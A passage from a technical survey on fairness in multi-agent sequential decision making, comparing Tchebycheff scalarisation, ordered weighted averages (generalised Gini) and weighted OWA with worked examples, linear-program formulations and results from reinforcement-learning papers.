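| Equal: (1, 1, 1) | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | C, on the sum |
| Exact nadir: (1/5, 1/4, 1/7) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | D |
| Approximate nadir: (1/4, 1/4, 1/7) | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | A, on the sum |

Each entry is the policy's largest weighted regret. The third agent's outcomes range from 1 to 8, so its regret of 7 under A scales to 1. The second agent's regret of 4 under C also scales to 1. An error of one unit in one agent's nadir then changes the choice from D to A, the most lopsided of the policies. Lotteries reduce this effect, with the exact weights leading to about (9.6, 8.1, 4.6) and the approximate ones to (10, 8, 4.5). Both still differ a good deal from the (9.45, 7.45, 5.45) that equal weights produce, entirely because of the choice of how to measure regret.

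### Which policies the weights can reach

A planner can make the Tchebycheff function select any Pareto-optimal vector v* by giving each agent the weight 1/(Iᵢ − v*ᵢ). (If an agent gets its ideal value under v*, the planner can raise the reference point slightly to avoid dividing by zero.) Every weighted regret under v* is then 1. A vector whose largest weighted regret was below 1 would have to give every agent more than v* does, which is impossible because v* is Pareto-optimal. A vector that tied would have to give every agent at least as much, and only v* does that. The result still holds with the sum term if ε is small enough, and when the feasible set is a finite menu or a convex polytope, a single ε works for every Pareto-optimal vector.

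The next table shows the largest weighted regrets under four sets of weights. Each set selects a different policy.

| Weights | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 1) | 7 | 10 | 8 | 8 | A |
| (3, 5, 15) | 105 | 15 | 20 | 30 | B |
| (1, 1, 4) | 28 | 5 | 4 | 8 | C |
| (3, 4, 6) | 42 | 15 | 16 | 12 | D |

No weighted sum of values selects D, as the first section showed. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026), which deals with two kinds of fairness in decisions about people, gives a similar example with three policies. Weighted sums find two of them, and a Tchebycheff rule finds all three.

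A weighted sum can miss policies that are much better balanced than those it finds. In the first section, for example, the even option (4, 4) always lost to (10, 0) or (0, 10). Helfrich, Herzel and colleagues (2023), in *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, review results showing that in maximisation problems, every policy found can be worse than a missed one for at least one agent by an arbitrarily large factor.

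Lotteries remove most of this advantage of the Tchebycheff function. In the same example, a fair coin toss gives expected values of (5, 5), which is better for both agents than (4, 4). The value vectors of randomised policies form a convex polytope. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums with positive weights cover all the Pareto-optimal randomised policies but can miss deterministic ones. Better coverage is therefore a strong reason to prefer the Tchebycheff function only if the planner must not randomise.

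The weights in the Tchebycheff function give control over which Pareto-optimal policy is chosen. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, two actions give two agents rewards of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), and every lottery between the actions is Pareto-optimal. As on the chain of decisions in the first section, maximizing a weighted sum selects one of the two actions when the weights differ and leaves all the lotteries tied when they are equal. With the Tchebycheff function, each pair of positive weights that adds up to 1 selects a different lottery, in which the probability of the second action equals the first agent's weight. Equal weights give rewards of (0.5, 0.5), and a weight of 0.7 on the first agent gives (0.62, 0.38).

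In a weighted sum, the weights set how much one agent must gain to make up for another's loss, while in the Tchebycheff function they set the proportions between the agents' regrets. Lin and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, all the weighted regrets are equal at the optimum, so an agent with twice the weight has half the regret. The planner cannot always achieve these proportions. If two agents want nearly the same thing, serving one also serves the other, and no choice of weights will keep their regrets far apart without making someone worse off and no one better off.

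### What the grid experiments tested

Perny and Weng tested this control in the grid experiments that the first section described for the weighted sum. They report that the Tchebycheff solutions were always balanced on the same 100 random instances.

Perny and Weng then made the problem harder. For each action in the starting state, they picked one of the two criteria at random and added 5 to its reward, when ordinary rewards lay between 0 and 1. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in that state, so the same criterion gets the bonus on every visit, and they report that every deterministic policy was unbalanced. A randomised policy can mix actions and so share the bonus between the criteria. They report that the Tchebycheff solutions were again well balanced.

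These results show that the linear program works, but they are a weak test of the rule, since the program minimises imbalance by construction. The account also leaves out cases where all four actions favour the same criterion, so randomising cannot share the bonus. If the four picks were independent, this would happen in one instance in eight. The experiments also had only two criteria, and the function's main weakness as a measure of fairness appears only with three or more.

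### Transfers that do not reach the worst off

Moving two units of value from the third agent to the second changes regrets of (4, 4, 0) to (4, 2, 2), which most people would call fairer. With equal weights, the augmented Tchebycheff function gives both the same score for every ε, because the largest regret is 4 and the sum is 8 in each case. A transfer that narrows the gap between two agents' regrets leaves the sum unchanged, and it lowers the largest regret only if it helps every agent who has that regret. With only two agents, such a transfer always lowers the largest regret, so the function always scores it as an improvement.

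C beats D for the same reason. Their largest regrets are equal, and C wins because its regrets total 8 instead of 9. Compared with C, D lowers the second agent's regret from 4 to 3 but raises the third agent's from 0 to 2. Someone who thinks the second-largest regret should count for more than the smallest could reasonably prefer D.

With many agents, the sum can even defeat the purpose of the rule. Ogryczak's *The Reference Point Method with Lexicographic Min-Ordering of Individual Achievements* gives an example with six criteria, where a score of 1 means that a plan meets the planner's target. One plan scores 1 on the first five criteria and 0.3 on the sixth. Five other plans each score 1.2 on four of the first five criteria and 0.3 on the other two. Every plan has the same lowest score, 0.3, so the sum decides, and the plans that miss a second target win by 5.4 to 5.3. No plan can score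 above 0.3 on the sixth criterion, and if the planner leaves it out, the plan that meets all the remaining targets wins, with a lowest score of 1 against 0.3.

This is a serious defect when the criteria are agents, because one agent whom no policy can help is enough to turn a rule about the worst off into a rule about the total for everyone else. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports a related criticism of machine learning methods that minimise the worst group's error: when there are many groups, these methods can overemphasise one.

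Ogryczak breaks max-min ties by applying leximin to the scores. He notes that this is the only way of breaking them under which a criterion that scores two plans equally never affects the choice between them. Applied to regrets, leximin ranks (4, 2, 2) above (4, 4, 0) and D above C, but it is still unstable. Ordered weighted regret, which the next section introduces, gives every regret some influence according to its rank.

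### Smoothed versions and why people use them

Much of the recent work on the Tchebycheff function uses a version without kinks, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024. It replaces the maximum with

μ log Σᵢ exp(λᵢ(Iᵢ − vᵢ)/μ),

where μ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. With n agents, this is never below the largest weighted regret and never more than μ log n above it, so a small μ gives a close approximation. As μ grows, the function behaves more and more like a weighted sum.

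Lin and colleagues smoothed the maximum to speed up training. Large systems such as neural networks improve by gradient descent, which takes many small steps in the direction that currently lowers the score fastest. With a plain maximum, that direction depends only on the worst objective, so training zigzags as different objectives become the worst. For convex problems, Lin and colleagues show that reaching an accuracy of δ takes on the order of 1/δ² steps with the plain maximum and 1/δ with the smooth one. They also trained one network to do three tasks on a dataset of indoor scenes. Compared with a separate network for each task, it did 5.67 per cent worse on average with the plain maximum and 8.54 per cent better with the smooth one. On a molecular dataset with eleven tasks, it did worse than separate networks with either function, by 252 per cent with the plain maximum and 58 per cent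 with the smooth one. None of this affects a planner with a small MDP, because the linear program handles the maximum exactly.

Smoothing does, however, change how the function treats the agents. On the menu, with all weights equal to 1, the smooth function selects D when μ is below about 3.6, C when μ is between about 3.6 and 12, and A when μ is larger. D beats C at small μ because C has two agents at the largest regret and D has only one, so C's sum of exponentials is larger. The smooth function also ranks (4, 2, 2) above (4, 4, 0) for every μ. The exponential curve steepens as regret grows, so with equal weights any transfer that narrows the gap between two agents' regrets lowers the score. This fixes the defect described in the previous subsection, although transfers among the better-off agents have a tiny effect when μ is small.

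The smooth version is also used for control and coverage. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, want one neural network that can produce a suitable policy for any weights a user supplies. They prove that in an MDP with randomised policies the smooth function has exactly one optimal value vector for each set of positive weights, and that this vector changes gradually with the weights, provided no weight gets too close to zero. With a weighted sum, the optimum can jump from one corner of the polytope to another. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the smooth version for the same reasons in problems where some policies break safety limits. They measure each objective against its best value among safe policies, so its regret never includes gains that only an unsafe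 policy could deliver.

Other recent work focuses more on how well training goes. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) compares a weighted sum with plain, augmented and smoothed Tchebycheff functions for designing things with generative models. One of its two steering methods became unreliable at large steps under the plain and augmented functions, which have kinks, while the other worked under all four. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems in resource allocation, the smooth function was the most robust choice by hypervolume when the Pareto front was far from convex. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of outcomes a set of policies covers. *Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design* (2026) uses the smooth function to propose new designs, with μ fixed at 0.05. The objectives in this work are mostly properties of a design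 or a robot's behaviour, so fairness is not an issue. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a plain weighted Tchebycheff function to video recommendation, with objectives such as watch time and likes, but its aim is still to explore the range of possible trade-offs.

A system that learns by trial and error does not know the ideal point, which is made up of each agent's best value. *GraphAllocBench* uses a running estimate, while Qiu and colleagues train one extra policy per agent, as part of the learning problem, to find its ideal. While an agent's ideal is estimated too low, the agent looks better served than it is, and the controller gives it less than it should.

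*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) describes a method that changes μ during training. Its robot has to search an area quickly without exposing itself. The method raises μ to keep learning stable when these objectives pull the policy in conflicting directions, and lowers it when the conflict eases. This is sensible for a robot. In a planner with several agents, however, μ determines how much the largest regret counts and whether D, C or A is chosen from the menu. Letting the optimiser set μ would therefore make a decision about fairness depend on how well the gradients agree.

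## What happens when weights follow rank from worst off to best off?

Max-min depends on one agent's value and minimax regret on one agent's shortfall. The small sums that planners add to these rules do little except break ties. An ordered weighted average, or OWA, gives every agent some influence and sets the amount by the agent's position. The planner sorts the values from smallest to largest, v₍₁₎ ≤ v₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍ₙ₎, and computes

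OWA(v) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎,

where the rank weights w₁, …, wₙ are non-negative and add up to 1. The weight w₁ goes to whichever agent is worst off. On the four-policy menu that is the third agent under A and the second agent under C. A policy worth (1, 12, 10) scores the same as A.

Ronald Yager introduced the OWA in 1988 as a way to combine criteria. He sorted from the largest value down, while Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2003), in *On solving linear programs with the ordered weighted averaging objective*, sort from the smallest up, as the formula above does. The economist John Weymark had already studied the same formula in 1981 as a measure of social welfare, with weights that decrease from the worst-off person to the best-off. That version is called the generalised Gini function, after the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. With three agents, the weights 5/9,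 3/9 and 1/9 give the average value multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient.

A planner can also choose the policy with the lowest ordered weighted regret, which puts the largest weight on the largest regret, the second-largest weight on the second-largest regret, and so on. Ogryczak, Perny and Weng proposed this in *On Minimizing Ordered Weighted Regrets in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2011) as a milder notion of fairness than minimax regret.

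### Earlier rules as choices of weights

Several rules from the previous sections are OWAs with particular weights. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) lists these cases for values, and the cases for regrets follow in the same way.

| Rank weights | Applied to values | Applied to regrets |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on the worst rank | Max-min | Minimax regret |
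| Equal weights | Largest total | Largest total |
| One large weight, the rest small and equal | Regularised max-min | Augmented Tchebycheff with λᵢ = 1 |
| Each weight vastly larger than the next | Leximin | Leximin on regrets |

Equal weights lead to the same choice in both columns because the policy with the smallest total regret also has the largest total value. The table has no sum that counts one agent more than another, because an OWA assigns weights by rank. Giving some agents more importance requires a second set of weights, which the next section adds.

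An OWA approaches leximin as the ratios between successive weights grow, but no fixed weights match leximin for all possible values. Ogryczak gives the example of (0.01, 1) and (0.02, 0.02). Leximin prefers the second vector, but an OWA does so only if w₁ is more than 98 times w₂. Ogryczak and Śliwiński warn that weights this far apart can cause serious numerical difficulties for a solver.

The third row shows why some transfers don't change the score under the augmented rules. These rules give the same weight to every rank except the worst, so moving value between two agents who both stay above the worst off has no effect. To reward transfers that narrow the gap between such agents, the weights must fall at every step from worst off to best off.

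### Two properties and their proofs

If every rank weight is positive, the policy with the highest OWA is Pareto-optimal. Raising some agents' values without lowering any others cannot lower any of the sorted values, and it must raise at least one because the total rises. The OWA therefore rises too, so a dominated policy cannot have the highest OWA. By the same argument, the policy with the lowest OWA of regrets is Pareto-optimal.

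If the weights are also strictly decreasing, every Pigou-Dalton transfer raises the score. Such a transfer moves value from a better-off agent i to a worse-off agent j, by less than the gap between them. Suppose first that the planner moves at most half the gap, in small steps. Agent i never falls below agent j, so j keeps the larger weight even if either of them passes other agents and changes rank. Each step therefore adds the amount moved times the difference between the two weights. The score doesn't jump when agents change places, so these gains add up to an increase. If the planner moves more than half the gap, i and j end up with the same two values as after a smaller transfer, but swapped, and the OWA doesn't depend on which agent has which value.

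With weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the transfer from (12, 10, 1) to (11, 11, 1) raises the score from 4.8 to 5.0, although max-min scores both outcomes the same. On regrets, moving from (4, 4, 0) to (4, 2, 2) lowers the ordered weighted regret from 3.6 to 3.2, but leaves the augmented Tchebycheff score unchanged.

Even with strictly decreasing weights, an OWA can share a problem with the augmented rules, which is that the total decides between plans when one target can't be met. In Ogryczak's example with six criteria, no plan can meet the sixth target. An OWA prefers the plan that meets the other five targets to the plans that miss one of them only if 0.7w₂ is larger than 0.2(w₃ + w₄ + w₅ + w₆). Weights that halve at each step satisfy this condition, but weights that decrease very slowly don't.

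### What fixed rank weights commit a planner to

The generalised Gini function can be interpreted using the game from the section on max-min. Suppose the opponent has a fixed set of weights, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and can only choose which agent gets which weight. To minimise the weighted sum, the opponent gives the largest weight to the worst-off agent, the next largest to the second-worst-off, and so on. The generalised Gini function is therefore the smallest of n! weighted sums, one for each way of assigning the weights to the n agents.

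The cautious planner in that section, who was sure that each agent's weight lay between 0.2 and 0.4, was already using such a function. A policy's score is lowest when the two worst-off agents get weight 0.4 each and the best-off gets 0.2, so the lowest possible scores given there are OWAs with those rank weights.

Weymark's axioms give a reason for fixed rank weights that doesn't involve an opponent. The ranking must compare every pair of outcomes consistently, small changes in the values must not reverse a strict preference (continuity), and the agents' names must not matter. The distinctive axiom, weak independence of income source, applies when two value vectors and a list of extra payments, one per agent, all put the agents in the same order from worst off to best off. Adding the payments to both vectors must then not change how the two vectors rank against each other. Together with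 continuity, this axiom makes the score a weighted sum with fixed weights within a given order of the agents. If we also require that no transfer to a worse-off agent lowers the score, the weights can't increase with rank.

Someone could reasonably reject the independence axiom. With weights 2/3 and 1/3, the vectors (1, 4) and (2, 2) tie at 2, and the product of the values is 4 for both. If everyone gets 10 more, the new vectors (11, 14) and (12, 12) still tie under the generalised Gini function, but their products are 154 and 144, so the unequal vector ranks higher by product. A person who thinks a gap of three matters less when everyone has more than ten will prefer the product's ranking. A planner who uses fixed rank weights must hold that a gap matters just as much at any level of prosperity.

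The planner must also accept that the rate of exchange between agents depends only on their ranks. With weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), one unit for the worst-off agent is worth two for the middle agent and six for the best-off, whether the worst-off agent trails by 0.01 or by 100. The generalised Gini function is still much less extreme than Hammond's equity condition, which ranks (7, 10, 1.1) above A. The generalised Gini function ranks it below A, scoring it 3.76 against 4.8.

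The rule assumes that the agents have equal claims. It also assumes that a unit of value means the same for each of them, because without a common unit, ranking them from worst off to best off has no meaning.

### One menu, four answers

The next table applies two sets of rank weights to the menu, first on the agents' values and then on their regrets.

| Quantity shared | Rank weights | A | B | C | D | Choice |
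|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values (higher is better) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 4.8 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 | B |
| Values (higher is better) | (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | 6.9 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.85 | C |
| Regrets (lower is better) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | D |
| Regrets (lower is better) | (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.15 | A |

Every row uses strictly decreasing weights and so rewards every transfer, but each row selects a different policy. The last row selects A, whose regrets of (0, 0, 7) are the most unequal of any policy but have the smallest sum. That row's weights decrease too gently for the inequality to outweigh the smaller sum.

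When the weights apply to values, C beats B if the worst-off agent's weight is below one half, because moving from B to C lowers the second agent's value by 1 and raises the other two agents' values by 1 each. When the weights apply to regrets, D beats C if the middle weight is more than twice the smallest. A planner who wants D has to defend both that condition on the weights and the choice to share out regrets instead of values.

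Allowing lotteries removes part of this sensitivity. When the weights are applied to regrets, both sets now select the lottery between A and C that leaves every agent 2.55 short of its ideal, which is also the minimax regret choice. When they are applied to values, the choice still depends on the weights. The steeper weights still select B, while the milder ones select a lottery worth about (8.73, 6.73, 6.73).

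When the decision maker's weights are unknown, they can be narrowed down by asking questions. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) describes a method that finds a good solution by presenting pairs of complete solutions and asking which is better. Because an OWA is linear in its weights, each answer rules out some of the remaining possible weights. On the menu, a planner who prefers B to C on values must put a weight of at least one half on the worst rank. On route-planning problems with 300 cities and seven criteria, the method needed at most 25 questions. This suits a single decision maker who weighs several criteria. When the values belong to different people, the answers reflect only what the person answering considers fair, and others may disagree. *LEMUR* (2026) uses the generalised Gini function to measure how well one policy serves several teachers with conflicting preferences,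 and describes the choice of such a function as a normative question.

### Turning the sort into a linear program

Sorting is not linear, so the planner can't put the OWA straight into the linear program for state-action frequencies. Because the generalised Gini function is the smallest of n! weighted sums, the planner could maximise a variable z that is no larger than any of them. This adds six constraints with three agents and about 21 trillion with 16. Ogryczak and Śliwiński point out that a solver can add these constraints as needed, because sorting the current values identifies the one that matters most. They also give a much smaller program, and a version for regrets works as follows.

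Let T₁ be the largest regret, T₂ the sum of the two largest, and so on up to Tₙ, the sum of all the regrets. The k-th largest regret is Tₖ − Tₖ₋₁, so the ordered weighted regret equals

(w₁ − w₂)T₁ + (w₂ − w₃)T₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Tₙ₋₁ + wₙTₙ.

For D, whose regrets are (4, 3, 2), these sums are 4, 7 and 9. With weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the formula gives 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.5, as in the table. Decreasing weights make every coefficient non-negative, which the rest of the derivation requires.

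Each Tₖ is itself the answer to a small linear program. Give each agent i a number uᵢ between 0 and 1, let these numbers add up to k, and maximise the sum of uᵢ times agent i's regret. The best choice is to set uᵢ = 1 for the k agents with the largest regrets. This is still awkward, because the planner wants to minimise the overall score and each Tₖ is a maximum. Every linear program that maximises has a dual, however, which minimises and reaches the same optimal value. Here the dual is

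Tₖ is the smallest value of k tₖ + Σᵢ dᵢₖ, subject to tₖ + dᵢₖ ≥ Iᵢ − vᵢ and dᵢₖ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

The variable tₖ is a threshold, and dᵢₖ is the amount by which agent i's regret exceeds it. For the two largest regrets under D, a threshold of 3 gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which is the correct sum, while a threshold of 4 gives 8, which is not the minimum. Setting the threshold to the k-th largest regret always gives the minimum.

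Now everything is a minimisation, and the planner can solve the parts together:

minimise Σₖ (wₖ − wₖ₊₁)(k tₖ + Σᵢ dᵢₖ), with wₙ₊₁ = 0,

subject to tₖ + dᵢₖ ≥ Iᵢ − vᵢ and dᵢₖ ≥ 0 for every i and k, together with the bookkeeping constraints on the frequencies.

As before, each vᵢ is a weighted total of the frequencies. The program adds n thresholds, n² excess variables and n² constraints to those of an ordinary MDP, or 12 variables and nine constraints for three agents. To maximise an OWA of values, the planner uses the sums of the k smallest values in the same way, with dᵢₖ as the amount by which agent i's value falls below the threshold.

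Ogryczak and Śliwiński say a solver can handle the program directly for up to a few dozen criteria. If the weights increased anywhere from worst off to best off, some coefficients would be negative and the planner would need variables restricted to 0 or 1, which usually make a problem much harder to solve.

### Applying the program to sequential decisions

Ogryczak and colleagues used linear programming to find the policy with the lowest ordered weighted regret in a multiobjective MDP, and they report that the method was efficient in their experiments. Dynamic programming, the usual fast method for MDPs, doesn't work for this rule, as a later section explains. In a large problem, the sorting adds little to the size of the program. With 16 agents it adds 272 variables and 256 constraints, while a problem with 10,000 states already has 10,000 bookkeeping constraints.

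The planner needs the extra variables only when there are three or more agents. With two agents, ordered weighted regret equals

(w₁ − w₂) × (largest regret) + w₂ × (sum of regrets),

which ranks policies exactly as the augmented Tchebycheff function does when λᵢ = 1 and ε = w₂/(w₁ − w₂). With weights 2/3 and 1/3, ε is 1. From three agents on, there is a regret in the middle, and the two rules can treat it differently.

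### Learning fair policies with neural networks

A linear program needs a complete list of states and transition probabilities, which is unavailable for many real systems. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, began the work on learning such policies by trial and error with neural networks. They require a fair solution to be Pareto-optimal, to treat identical users alike and to respect Pigou-Dalton transfers, and they use the generalised Gini function because it meets all three requirements.

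They adapted three standard learning algorithms. The deep Q-network (DQN) trains a neural network to predict the future reward from each action. Their version predicts a separate reward for each agent and picks the action whose predictions have the best generalised Gini score. They point out that this maximises the average score over random outcomes instead of the score of the average outcome. With weights 2/3 and 1/3, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an average score of 3.3, while the average outcome, (5, 5), scores 5. Because the generalised Gini function is concave, the average score can never exceed the score of the average outcome, so the algorithm maximises a lower bound on the intended objective.

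The other two algorithms, A2C and PPO, adjust the policy directly, and their adapted versions are designed to optimize the intended objective. At each step they compute the policy change that would help each agent, then average these changes using the rank weights. The agent who is currently worst off gets the largest weight.

They tested the algorithms on three simulated problems: balancing the populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, timing the traffic lights at a junction of four roads, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers. In all three, the versions trained on the generalised Gini function scored higher on that function than the original versions. In the species problem, the Gini-trained versions produced a lower total population density, but the densities of the two species were less unequal. PPO did best on the traffic problem.

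Their rank weights halve at each step, a pattern that later work has also used. This is a strong assumption because each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights after it. With 16 computers, a gain of one unit for the worst-off outweighs a loss of one unit for each of the other 15, and the worst-off has 32,768 times the weight of the best-off.

A policy trained on this objective may still be very unequal. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a robot that gathers four crops on a grid, where each crop is treated as an agent. The crops regrow at different speeds and have different values. The table gives averages for the original algorithms and for versions trained on the generalised Gini function.

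| Algorithm | Objective in training | Total | Worst crop | Best crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Total reward | 700.32 | 0.01 | 700.15 |
| PPO | Generalised Gini | 483.12 | 52.12 | 203.46 |
| A2C | Total reward | 599.80 | 0.01 | 599.59 |
| A2C | Generalised Gini | 613.50 | 0.00 | 613.33 |
| DQN | Total reward | 529.89 | 0.09 | 505.61 |
| DQN | Generalised Gini | 618.93 | 0.05 | 558.65 |

With PPO, changing the objective reduced the total by 31 per cent and gave every crop a substantial share, but with A2C one crop still received almost everything. The proof about transfers applies to the best policy under the rule, which training may not find. For example, a robot that never harvests melons learns little about how to raise the melon score. Each average covers only five training runs, and the worst crop's result under PPO varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 28.

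The same paper's main proposal is to steer a policy already trained for total reward. The policy stays frozen. A second network predicts how each action will affect the generalised Gini score, and the method multiplies the frozen policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with this prediction. On the crop problem, steering PPO raised the total to 804.14 but left the worst crop at 0.03. This may be because multiplication can't do much for an action that the frozen policy almost never takes. On the species problem, the steered policies were more even than all the others tested, including those trained on the generalised Gini function from the start.

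People can disagree about the weights, so it would be useful to train once and choose them later. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train a single network that takes the weights as an input. They use hypervolume to compare the range of policies it offers with the range other methods offer. Their best version scored 2.91 on the species problem, against 2.82 for the strongest competing method, and 24.40 against 17.51 on a problem of gathering gold, gems and stones (the units differ between problems). On an advertising problem with seven products, it scored 10.62 against 10.55, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs.

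They also tested the network on the weights (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), which it had not seen in training. If the larger weight always goes to the worse-off species, as the generalised Gini function requires, these give only two distinct rules, because (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) are the same rule and (0.5, 0.5) is the plain average.

The choice of weights makes no difference when the agents are interchangeable. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies systems with many such agents, such as a fleet of identical taxis. If the agents are randomly assigned to a policy's roles before it starts, each agent's expected value becomes the average of the old values, so the total stays the same and the inequality disappears. The generalised Gini function is concave and doesn't depend on which agent gets which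 value, so its score can't fall. The planner can therefore maximise the average, which is a much easier problem, as long as the resulting policy treats all agents alike. The argument requires agents that are identical in every respect that matters to the system, so it doesn't apply to the four-policy menu, where the agents want different things.

Tu and colleagues checked the result on a machine replacement problem, where they could compute the exact optimum for small cases. With five machines and one of their two cost structures, the best possible generalised Gini score was 13.77. Their learning method reached 12.96 when trained on five machines alone and 13.28 when trained on several fleet sizes together. A standard index rule for such problems reached 12.47, and random choice reached 8.95.

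Their taxi experiments, based on New York trip records, show that a planner can easily lose this equality in practice. The policy decides how many taxis should take each action, and a separate step decides which ones. When that step picked taxis at random, the generalised Gini score stayed close to the average. For ten taxis in a small part of Manhattan, the score was 70.64 and the average was 72.18. When it always sent the lowest-numbered taxis first, the average hardly changed, but the generalised Gini score fell clearly below it.

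## How can some agents be given a larger claim than others?

An OWA gives every agent an equal claim. But a planner may want a tenant with forty employees to count for more than a tenant with four, or a customer who has paid for priority to count for more than one who hasn't. In *The Weighted OWA Operator*, Torra (1997) dealt with a similar problem in combining sources of information. An OWA treats all sources as equally reliable, while a weighted mean lets their reliability differ but ignores rank. Torra's weighted OWA, or WOWA, uses two lists of weights, each adding up to 1. The rank weights set how much the worst-off position counts, and the importance weights set how much each agent counts.

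### From rank weights to a curve

If the worst-off of three agents holds half the total importance, it fills more than one of the three positions, so the first rank weight alone doesn't determine how much it should count. WOWA therefore turns the rank weights into a curve W that assigns a weight to any share of the total importance. With n agents, the curve starts at 0, reaches w₁ at 1/n and w₁ + w₂ at 2/n, and continues in this way up to 1. Torra's definition allows several curves through these points, and the work described below joins the points with straight lines. For the rank weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the curve is at 0.6 after one third of the importance and at 0.9 after two thirds.

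The planner scores a list of regrets in four steps.

1. Sort the regrets from largest to smallest.
2. Go down the list adding up the agents' importance weights, and note the running total after each agent.
3. Read the height of the curve at each running total.
4. Give each agent a weight equal to the rise in the curve since the previous agent, multiply it by the agent's regret, and add up the results.

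For values instead of regrets, the planner sorts from smallest to largest and does the rest in the same way.

Policy D from the menu has regrets (4, 3, 2). If the importance weights are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), their running totals are 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and the curve's values at those points are 0.75, 0.925 and 1. The agents' weights are the differences between successive values, 0.75, 0.175 and 0.075, so D scores 4 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.175 + 2 × 0.075 = 3.675. The table shows the scores of all four policies under several sets of importance weights, with the rank weights unchanged. Lower scores are better.

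| Importance weights | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 | D |
| (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | 3.15 | 4.35 | 3.7 | 3.675 | A |
| (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | 3.15 | 3.75 | 3.7 | 3.375 | A |
| (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 5.25 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | C |

Policy A gives the first two agents no regret and the third a regret of 7. Giving either of the first two more importance leaves less for the third, so A's score falls. Policy C is chosen when the third agent has half the total importance, because it gives that agent its best result.

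### Counting an agent more than once

*Ordered weighted enhancement of preference modeling in the reference point method* (Ogryczak, 2010) gives a simpler way to read the formula, in which an agent with double importance counts as two agents with the same result. With importance weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the regrets of D become (4, 4, 3, 2), one entry for each quarter of the importance. The curve gives these entries the weights 0.45, 0.30, 0.175 and 0.075, so their ordinary OWA is again 3.675.

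*Using the WOWA operator in robust discrete optimization problems* (Kasperski and Zieliński, 2015) explains that OWA and the weighted mean are both special cases of WOWA. When all agents are equally important, each running total falls on one of the points that define the curve, so each agent gets the rank weight for its position and WOWA is an OWA. When the rank weights are equal, the curve is a straight line from 0 to 1, so each agent's weight equals its importance and WOWA is a weighted mean.

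The slope of the curve limits how far rank can raise or lower an agent's weight. With decreasing rank weights, an agent's weight is between n × wₙ and n × w₁ times its importance. For the rank weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the range is 0.3 to 1.8 times. An agent with importance 0.01 never gets a weight above 0.018, however badly off it is, so low importance can remove most of the protection that an OWA gives the worst off.

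Kasperski and Zieliński use WOWA for choices under risk, with scenarios in place of agents and probabilities in place of importance weights. They compare three routes through a network under four cost scenarios. The first costs 10 with probability 0.5 and at most 2 otherwise, the second costs between 5 and 8, and the third always costs 6. The first has the lowest expected cost, 5.6. With rank weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0), however, its worst scenario gets a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, which raises its score to 8.28. The second scores 6.32 and the third scores 6, so WOWA favours the third, whose cost is certain. This is the approach of rank-dependent utility, a theory of choice that the economist John Quiggin introduced to describe people who give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. The same formula applies to agents, but the justification doesn't automatically carry over. As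 Rawls's distinction between the two uses of maximin showed, a person's dislike of risk is no reason to favour a worse-off tenant.

### Objections to the formula

Llamazares, in *An analysis of some functions that generalizes weighted means and OWA operators*, argues that WOWA can give results its users would not expect. In one example, four sensors measure the same quantity, with importance weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1). To guard against a faulty sensor, the user sets the rank weights to (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which should discard the highest and lowest readings. If the readings are 10, 5, 6 and 4, the user expects the average of 5 and 6. WOWA instead gives 7.9, because the most important sensor gave the reading of 10 and its importance weight of 0.5 extends into the middle ranks. This is higher than both the weighted mean, 7.6, and the OWA, 5.5.

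A WOWA score outside the range between the weighted mean and the OWA is easier to accept when the rule is applied to agents. On the menu, B has a WOWA score of 4.35 when the first agent has half the importance, against a weighted mean of 3.5 and an OWA of 4. The first agent is both the most important and the worst off under B, so it is reasonable for its importance and its position to reinforce each other. The other part of the objection still applies, because other agents may affect the score even when a planner puts all the rank weight on the worst-off position, as an example below shows.

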